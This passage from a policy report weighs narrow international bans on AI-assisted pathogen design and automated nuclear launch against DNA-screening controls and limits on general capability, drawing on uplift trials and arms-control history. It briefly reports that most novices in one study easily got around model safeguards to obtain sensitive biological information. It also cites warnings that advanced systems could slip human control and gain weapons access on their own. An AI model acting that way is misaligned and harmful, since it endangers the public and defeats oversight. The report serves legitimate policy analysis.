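Two months later, the presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this understanding in a television interview, but according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included it. China is evidently willing to talk, but the talks have so far produced about as little as Lewis would have predicted.

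Even some supporters of cooperation would not ask for more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It disagrees with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

A related complaint is that such agreements bind only the countries willing to join them. In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries, including China, attended a summit in Seoul on military AI. The resulting text called it essential to keep human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that the text was not legally binding and that China did not sign it. Yet that November, according to Yang, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should decide whether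 to use nuclear weapons. A year earlier, Breaking Defense had reported no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction on AI, and the agreement between Xi and Biden was not binding. The sequence supports Lewis's advice about the number of parties, since China agreed with one rival on a principle that it had declined to endorse at a large summit.

States can also sign a ban and then break it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) attributes this failure partly to the treaty's reliance on states reporting on themselves.

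Lewis wrote about pathogens, where even a perfect agreement among the great powers would leave out most of the people who might misuse a model. His argument is much weaker against a ban on automated nuclear launch. As Yang notes, nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command. Few states would therefore need to negotiate, and their leaders already fear nuclear war. The remaining problem is cheating, so the objection to a launch ban depends mostly on whether rivals could check compliance.

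### Banning what nobody wants

Lewis's account of biological weapons is also a version of the low-utility argument. Supporters of narrow bans think the weapons' low value makes an agreement possible, but Lewis thinks the same disincentives will restrain states with or without one.

The redundancy objection holds that a ban on something nobody wants changes nothing. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* contrasts such a ban with one on conventional autonomous weapons, which armies do want. It argues that a country that has these weapons has "no incentive" to agree not to deploy them, because it would be giving up a military advantage. On this view, governments sign bans only on what they have already decided not to do. Signing such a ban may even do harm if it takes up diplomats' time and lets leaders claim to have dealt with military AI.

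The best reply is that a state's interests can change. *AI and Arms Control*, a paper by Scharre and Lamberth, favours small steps now because they can make later arms control more feasible. Before a use exists, no company sells it and no officer's career or war plan depends on it. A government can then promise to do without it and offend almost nobody at home, whereas ten years later the same promise may mean cancelling a programme.

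A use can also develop without anyone choosing it. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. He wants governments to do this "homework before paying a terrible price". Nuclear launch, for example, could become fully automated without anyone wanting a machine to start a war. An air force might buy faster warning software, then a planning tool that ranks the responses, and then train its officers to approve the top one within a minute. A rule agreed in advance would give someone a reason to stop before the last step.

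This works only if the rule is specific. The Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, requires humans to be involved. An officer with one minute to decide whether to press a button arguably meets that requirement, so a vague early promise may settle very little.

The reply is also less persuasive for pathogens, because the Biological Weapons Convention settled expectations among states half a century ago, though not expectations of companies. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that AI developers have begun testing their own models for weapons-related abilities, and that new laws in California, New York and the European Union do not specifically address those tests. Outsiders may never see the results. A ban on AI help with pathogens would probably be open to the charge of redundancy unless it put duties on developers.

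Whether the objection holds for automated launch depends on how valuable nuclear states really think the automation is, and on whether any of them suspects that a rival wants it.

### Guarding supplies and watching for misuse

A pathogen design does no damage until someone turns it into a living agent. That step takes materials, equipment and skill, and many biosecurity specialists would rather place the controls there.

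Existing treaties are poorly suited to advanced biology. According to INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, governments drafted them for state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities for battlefield use. Advanced biology now takes place in universities, start-ups and contract laboratories with suppliers worldwide. The article describes a "profound mismatch" between the treaties and the current risks, though it does not call the treaties obsolete.

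In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model usually has no information about the purpose of a request. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from someone planning to steal the recipient's password, and the model cannot distinguish the two. An email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect attempts to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands to fail easily, because more developers would have to comply as the cost of building a given model falls, and one leak could undo the effort. Such restrictions would also concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build the models.

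Some critics of narrow bans would rather make society more resilient, meaning better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever tool the attacker used. In biology, they favour checks on dangerous materials, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. These defences would also apply to a terrorist who didn't use AI, and most of them would help in a natural epidemic.

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, by the American research organisation RAND (2026), turns these ideas into a plan. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. The report traces the actions that could lead to an AI-enabled biological attack and proposes nine measures at different stages. The last column of the table is an inference from RAND's summary.

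| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include | Do they act on AI or its users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models; managed access to sensitive AI systems | Yes |
| Screen products and customers | 1 | Wider checks on biological precursors and their buyers | No |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning; attribution, which means finding out who was responsible; rapid outbreak response | No |
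| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use models; sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Largely |

RAND expects different measures to work against different attackers. A lone individual with little money or training may fail if nobody will supply the materials or information. A well-funded group or state programme can get around such barriers, so RAND would try to deter it by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. Detection matters for both, because actions that look harmless separately can be a warning sign when one agency sees them together.

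The nine measures only partly support the case for leaving AI models alone, since as many as five of them concern AI systems or the people using them. Two other proposals from 2026 also combine measures on AI with measures outside it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends removing dangerous information and filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools, alongside better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, a policy framework that the AI company Anthropic published in June combines duties for developers with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. RAND also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Those safeguards therefore still depend,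 though to a lesser extent, on the cooperation from other countries that Lewis thinks is so hard to get.

*AI biosecurity*, a Noahpinion post, argues against relying on resilience. Programmers can repair software faults, but nobody understands the human body well enough to do the same for it, so "our bodies will never be fortresses". The post concludes that governments must work as hard as they can to prevent anyone from creating catastrophic pathogens. This is a fair objection to depending on vaccines and hospitals, but it does not show that the prevention has to happen inside an AI model, since an attacker who cannot get the materials cannot create the pathogen either.

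### The new rules on ordering DNA

Most of these specialists want to control synthetic DNA. Researchers order sequences online or print them in their own laboratories on a benchtop synthesiser. Comparatively few suppliers serve a very large number of customers, and suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while honest customers still get their material cheaply and easily.

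Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. The letter, quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, describes "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds". AI companies have an obvious interest in rules that fall on a different industry, but FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

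On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on screening, 15 months after the deadline in the president's own executive order. The fullest account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and works like this:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
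- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests suppliers by trying to get past their checks.
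- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

Earlier rules relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that *Science* magazine found "tempered praise" among biosecurity experts, whose comments 王 (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but worries that a determined buyer could exploit the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only in the United States, that they do not cover machines already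 in laboratories, and that synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

The policy's largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money may still buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers the whole market. RAND worries about a lone attacker, who is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Until Congress acts, the policy protects against such a person only if suppliers choose to screen everyone.

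Even so, this approach has one clear advantage over a treaty, which is that it may not need multilateral diplomacy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access could spread screening around the world through commercial incentives instead. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to meet American standards whatever its own government thought. The mechanism will be weak while the rules cover only federally funded buyers, but it avoids most of the obstacles that Lewis describes.

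Controls on materials also burden honest research less than a rule that removes biological knowledge from a model. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk biology takes a similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent in a project that began on a computer, and it treats purely computational work differently.

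Screening DNA orders does little to stop a state. A government with a weapons programme can make its own DNA or order a domestic supplier to ignore the screening list. The case for controlling materials instead of AI skills therefore applies mainly to individuals and small groups, and its strength depends on whether developers can remove a dangerous skill from a general model. If they can do so cheaply and permanently, governments have no reason to choose between the two controls. If removal fails or makes the model useless for medicine, screening DNA orders is the better control.

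### Limiting general capability instead

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would cover any AI with that level of ability, whatever its intended use.

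The reasoning is easiest to follow from the position of someone drafting a list of forbidden uses. The list has to name each use in advance, but a system more capable than its makers could do harm in ways that nobody thought to write down. A rule about use also addresses a human user. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, argues that advanced systems will become increasingly able to cause catastrophic harm "without the involvement of any human intermediary". A treaty can tell a general not to connect a model to the missiles, but it gives no protection against a system that gains access by itself. On this view, automated launch and engineered pathogens are two examples of what an uncontrolled system might do, and a government that banned only those would have mistaken the examples for the problem. (LawAI's own remedy is an unusual one. It would give such systems certain legal rights,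 including the right to make contracts and hold property.)

Industry leaders sometimes use similar language. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly smarter superintelligence. He did not ask for a ban. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared his essay and told Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The president, by contrast, opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

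*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Below the threshold, developers would carry on as before. Above it, they would face audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Computing power is easier to measure than intentions or skills, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods would let developers reach dangerous abilities below the threshold.

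The low-utility argument does not help with any of this, because general-purpose AI is among the most valuable things a state could give up. Supporters of a limit have to rely on the size of the danger. In the earlier inequality, U is enormous, but so is R, the harm to a state if others go ahead, and a developer that loses control of its own system harms its own country too. Anyone who accepts that estimate can favour a ban that gives up this much, provided it would restrain others.

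Lewis's doubts seem to apply even more strongly here. If governments will barely put in writing a promise about something they do not want, they seem unlikely to give up something they want badly. Advocates can answer with Lewis's own first condition, shared fear, which made the Cold War agreements possible. Losing control over AI would threaten both Beijing and Washington, whereas neither seems very frightened by the other's use of AI in biology. But both governments would have to feel that fear before they reached an agreement, and Trump's remarks suggest that the White House does not yet feel it.

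Others doubt that capability is the natural target for regulation. A separate LawAI analysis suggests that states worried about advanced AI would most naturally build international controls around the riskiest uses, as the European Union has done. That approach will be enough only if restrictions on a few uses remain effective as the underlying models grow more capable.

### Stepping stone or substitute

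People who want limits on general AI disagree about whether to support narrow bans in the meantime. A small agreement might lead to a larger one, or it might satisfy the public and reduce the pressure for further limits. There is a good example of each from the Cold War.

In 1968 Britain proposed that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because a biological ban looked easier to get. Other governments feared that separating the two would weaken the effort to ban chemical weapons. To address this concern, negotiators included an article in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 that committed its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, with the inspectors that the earlier treaty lacked. It took 21 years, and the end of the Cold War probably did more to bring it about than the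 article did, but the earlier, smaller treaty had not prevented it.

By the early 1960s, people were alarmed about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in milk and in children's teeth. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its preamble stated the goal of ending all tests "for all time". The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Much of the public pressure to end testing disappeared along with most of the fallout. States did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

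A ban on automated launch would share a weakness with the test ban, because it would address the most frightening image of military AI without changing the competition to build stronger systems. Presidents could point to it whenever someone like Ansari asked for more. Supporters can reply that no comprehensive limit is on offer, so refusing the smaller agreement would gain nothing, and that a promise between nuclear powers has value even if no other agreement follows.

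A ban on AI help with pathogens is a more plausible stepping stone to limits on general capability than a launch ban, if it applies to developers. To enforce it, governments would need to know who is training the most capable models, test those models before release, agree on what counts as a dangerous result and have the authority to stop a release. A limit on general capability would require nearly all of the same things. Outside government, NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, have begun some of this work by setting up a working group of groups from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to improve tests of what AI models can do in biology. Negotiators who wanted a threshold that covered both sides' models would need tests that both sides trusted. A launch ban would create little of this, because it concerns the armed forces and their command systems and gives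 nobody a reason to examine a model in a company's laboratory.

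## Do states gain little from AI help with pathogen design?

Nearly every state has already promised not to design a disease as a weapon. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its parties never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The word "develop" seems to cover work done before anyone has grown a pathogen, so a government laboratory would probably breach the convention just by using an AI model to design one for war.

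Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that the treaty needs no new definition for AI, because its purpose test applies however an agent was designed. Another paper from the same competition for young biosecurity specialists, NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), finds an "accountability vacuum" and wants a wider definition that includes harm to infrastructure and combined cyber and biological threats. Bijl and colleagues have the stronger argument, partly because a wider definition would give the treaty's members more to disagree about. They describe a case from 1996, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft and the members could not agree on whether insects counted as biological weapons.

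A purpose test has a gap for AI companies, because a developer that publishes a model with dangerous biological capabilities usually has no hostile purpose and may simply have tested the model badly. Bijl and colleagues describe a similar problem with laboratories, where they consider malicious intent "practically impossible to prove". They propose grading each site on things an outsider can observe, such as staff vetting, the quality of safety plans and willingness to accept an audit. Negligence would then count against a laboratory even if nobody there meant any harm. An AI-specific ban could similarly require developers of tools and services to test their models and block dangerous help, whatever they intended.

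### Private users and Resolution 1540

The convention binds states, which must then pass laws for everyone on their territory. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) deals with private users more directly. It requires governments to outlaw the manufacture, acquisition, development or use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by any "non-State actor", meaning a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. Governments must also outlaw attempts, assistance and financing. The resolution applies even to countries that never joined the convention, because it rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council bind every UN member.

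Those laws would cover a company that knowingly helped a terrorist design a pathogen, but probably not one whose chatbot did so without anyone noticing, since criminal laws against assistance usually require knowledge. Yet the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution partly to worry about unregulated manufacturers, shippers and brokers who were selling weapons-related goods and knowledge. A developer with weak safeguards could accidentally become such a supplier.

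The resolution also obliges states to control "related materials". These include technology that could be used for the "design" of a biological weapon, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers the technology or a state has put it on a national control list. A government could therefore bring a biological design tool within the resolution by adding it to its own export control list, with no new treaty. Nicolini claims in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution does not account for intangible, dual-use AI. This is partly right. The definition is broad enough to cover such AI, but no state has to list any particular model, and the Council only calls on governments to draw up lists "when necessary". An agreement on AI would add a shared list, or at least a shared minimum.

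### What biological weapons have been worth

This law doesn't show that states think the weapons are worthless. They might have signed for other reasons, and the two largest Cold War programmes give conflicting evidence about whether states value the weapons.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His public statement came close to arguing that the weapons had little use, calling their consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping an offensive capability. A few months later Nixon also gave up military work on toxins, a decision that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to Matthew Meselson,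 a biologist who advised federal agencies.

The programme's own results cast doubt on the claim that germ weapons were useless. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, says American scientists had shown in secret field trials that the weapons could kill on a very large scale. The review suggests that planners were afraid hostile countries in the Third World would build germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By renouncing them, Nixon could tell those countries that the weapons had little military value, a message the review calls "misleading". Another likely motive was the heavy criticism the United States faced for spraying herbicides in the Vietnam War. Giving up germ weapons answered some of the critics while letting the army keep the herbicides and tear gas it was actually using.

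The Americans therefore gave up a weapon that worked, or at least seemed to, but added little to an arsenal that already included thousands of nuclear warheads. It would have added much more to a small enemy's arsenal. This fits the low-utility argument quite well, so long as military utility means the gain over whatever else a state has. It is also a reason to be careful with official claims, including today's, that a weapon is useless, because a government that wants its rivals to leave a weapon alone has good reason to disparage it in public, whatever its own tests have found.

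The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads, but it made the opposite choice. It signed the convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

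The Soviet program is the hardest case for the view that states give up biological weapons because they don't want them. Military planning partly explains the program, though historians still know rather little about how Soviet commanders meant to use what the scientists made. Suspicion of the United States also contributed. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991. Scientists' ambition also played a part. Soviet biology had fallen far behind during the decades when the state suppressed genetics, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won money for modern molecular biology partly by telling the leadership that it could produce new kinds of weapon.

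Ovchinnikov pitched a new technology to leaders who were afraid of missing out on it, before anyone could measure its military value. A scientist with a biological design tool could make much the same pitch today, and a government could fund the weapon without proof that it would be useful.

The Soviet case also shows that signing the convention is weak evidence of how much a state values biological weapons. The convention has no inspections, so the Soviet Union could easily sign it and keep its programme. Even so, the Americans did not make a bad bargain. They gave up their biological weapons while the Soviets kept theirs, and the nuclear balance between them did not noticeably change for two decades. Iraq, similarly, loaded bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them, presumably because it expected terrible retaliation.

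Some states may still disagree with the American judgement of 1969. In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies having one.

### Disease as a weapon of war

Contagious agents are too slow, unpredictable and hard to test to meet the standards militaries set for other weapons. People fall ill days after infection, so a disease cannot stop an attack that is under way. Its spread depends on factors the attacker does not control, including weather, travel, the population's immunity and how quickly doctors react. It may reach neutral countries, allies and eventually the attacker's own towns. Vaccinating its own people beforehand would take the attacker a long time and reveal the plan. The attacker also has no good way to test such a weapon, because the only realistic test is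 an epidemic.

Blowback is less of a risk with anthrax and other agents that do not pass easily between people, so it is a weaker argument against biological weapons in general than against contagious ones. These agents act more like a slow poison gas, and much of the Cold War work concentrated on them. The better argument that states gain little from them is that modern conventional weapons can usually do the same damage faster and more predictably.

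AI could weaken some of these objections. NTI warns of "highly targeted or controllable agents attractive to malicious actors". If designers could predict how an agent would behave, it would have more military value, because unpredictability is its main drawback. This may not happen soon, since a model's predictions about a population are hard to check without an outbreak, and a living agent keeps evolving after release, so control at the design stage may not last. The same tools would also help the other side recognise the disease and develop a treatment. But a weapons programme takes years to build, so a government deciding whether to keep the option has to guess what the tools of the 2030s will be able to do.

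A state's belief about how much AI helps might matter more than how much it actually helps. *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado sobre armas* lists the perceived difficulty of developing the weapons among the factors that could influence a state's decision to start a programme. If leaders came to believe that AI had made the work easy, some might start a programme even if it had not.

### Attack, defence and keeping the skill from terrorists

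States have at least three separate interests in AI help with pathogens, and a ban affects each of them differently.

Nuclear powers seem to gain little today from AI help with designing pathogens for offensive use, though a state without nuclear weapons or a strong air force may see more value in it.

Defensive research is very valuable, and governments are paying for it. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines with AI, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The second task requires researchers to find out what models can do in the wrong hands, so some officials will want access to models that can still help design pathogens.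 A ban would greatly hinder this work unless it included an exemption, but an exemption would leave the skill with the governments that could use it to build a weapon.

Almost every government wants to keep terrorists from learning to design pathogens. A ban on AI help with pathogen design serves that interest by making the help harder to find, even if a rival state runs a secret weapons programme. As protection against the rival itself, a promise to abstain is useful only if the rival abstains too.

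The inequality from the first part of this report needs one more term to show this. Let T be the harm a state expects if terrorists succeed, and let q and q0 be the chances that they refrain or fail, with and without the ban. The state should accept when

(p − p0) × R + (q − q0) × T > U + C

If every rival state breaks the ban, p equals p0 and the first term is zero. With invented values of 50 for T, 0.90 for q0 and 0.96 for q, the second term is 3. If U and C are each 1, the state still does better to accept the ban.

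The result depends on how rivals break the ban. A rival that runs a secret laboratory does not change q, but one that lets its companies publish a capable open-weight model with the dangerous skill gives that skill to everyone, including terrorists. If q then falls to 0.91, the second term is only 0.5 and the ban is no longer worthwhile. This part of the argument therefore depends on whether other governments control their developers. They have a selfish reason to do so, because an epidemic started by a terrorist would probably reach them too.

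Diplomatic history gives this some support. Talks on a binding inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. Three years later the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep biological weapons from private groups but doesn't change states' duties to one another. The great powers found it easier to agree on denying these weapons to private groups than on accepting inspections themselves. Carrying out the resolution has been harder, and political deadlock has held up the committee that oversees it.

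The case for a pathogen ban therefore rests mostly on preventing the spread of biological weapons. A state doesn't have to believe these weapons are useless to accept it, and it would still hold if a rival turned out to think they are useful. But it does depend on AI giving private people real help in making them, which researchers have been trying to measure.

### Who gets help from AI

There were good reasons to expect a large effect. By early 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific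 training to develop biological weapons.

Written tests don't involve laboratory work, however. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a laboratory trial of AI assistance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks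 that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps before stopping. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

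Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

This is only partly reassuring, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

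### Why the novices failed

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and cannot easily get from text. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. If he is right and the barrier is practical skill, better models will not remove it quickly.

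*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has since checked the participants' conversations with the models against their notebooks. It concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any bench work, a choice that a good adviser could have settled at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had started bench work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

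That is a success rate of 41 per cent for the manual part, compared with the 21 per cent that the original count implied, so much of the trouble was bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, also said that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

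The 41 per cent figure needs caution because people who spotted the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more capable at the bench. If so, better advice would not bring everyone else up to their level. The reanalysis covers one of the five tasks, and nobody has yet repeated the whole trial with current models. The reanalysis shows that a newer model could plausibly help more, but not by how much.

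*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), goes further. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on attackers' inexperience to protect them. The sceptics have some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, then used nerve gas in its attack on the Tokyo subway. But Aum had no AI to consult, and one failure thirty years ago is weak evidence about what a similar group could do now.

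AI already helps a great deal with biological work done on a computer. A review called *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biological tasks, none of them in a laboratory. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting around the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information. But on one demanding virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, apparently because the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

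If so, automating more of the work could matter more than improving the chatbot. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that carry out biological work with software tools, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. A robot doesn't need tacit knowledge in the ordinary sense, but someone still has to own, supply and repair it.

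Developers' own trials have so far added limited evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which ten novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with the company's new model, Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The exercise involved no laboratory work. Reflection says that the result was not statistically significant and that it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the exercise had only twenty participants and no group working without AI. It provides some evidence about whether Beam is more dangerous than what is already available, but very little about how much either model helps.

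Forecasters have tried to estimate the danger such findings imply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical future version of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The risk presumably rises less than the success rate because a would-be attacker needs more than skill. Some DNA suppliers, for example, screen their orders.

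### Skilled users and states

All these trials tested novices, but a government weapons programme would have virologists, equipment and years to work. It would have no use for a chatbot that explains basic technique, but it might find one that saves an expert six months very useful.

Capable users may well gain more from AI than novices. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can fit a model's suggestions into existing work, notice when they are wrong and ask precise questions, while a novice may lack the knowledge to do any of this. They suggest this may be one reason their results look so modest beside recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. Their trial could not test the idea, because all the participants were novices, and it cannot show what a state with a military laboratory would gain. But wrong answers seem to have caused many participants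 to fail, and an expert would probably have caught more of those errors.

If AI helps skilled people most, its value to a weapons programme could be rising even while published trials find modest effects, which would weaken the argument that states gain little from it. Those trials will not settle this, and a government that had measured how much AI helped its own weapons scientists would be unlikely to publish the result. For now, the belief that states gain little from this use of AI depends on the long-standing difficulties of using disease in war, and hardly at all on evidence that AI doesn't help make pathogens.

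## Do nuclear states gain little from automated launch?

Germ weapons are slow and hard to control, so generals can usually do without them. Nuclear weapons don't have these drawbacks, but automated launch would change only whether a person or a machine gives the order to fire them. It therefore has military value only if the person is dead, out of contact or too slow.

An enemy might try to bring about the first two by destroying the capital at the start of a war and killing everyone authorized to order retaliation. An enemy that expects this to work has a reason to try it, and a machine that would fire back anyway removes that reason.

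Nuclear states risk responding too slowly because warning times are short. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack, which leaves the president a few minutes to make a decision that a machine could make in seconds. If the country's missiles sit in silos that the incoming warheads can destroy, waiting may mean losing them.

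An automated system for retaliating after a country's leaders have been killed can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. A system for launching before incoming missiles land has to act on radar and satellite data, so it is far more exposed to false alarms.
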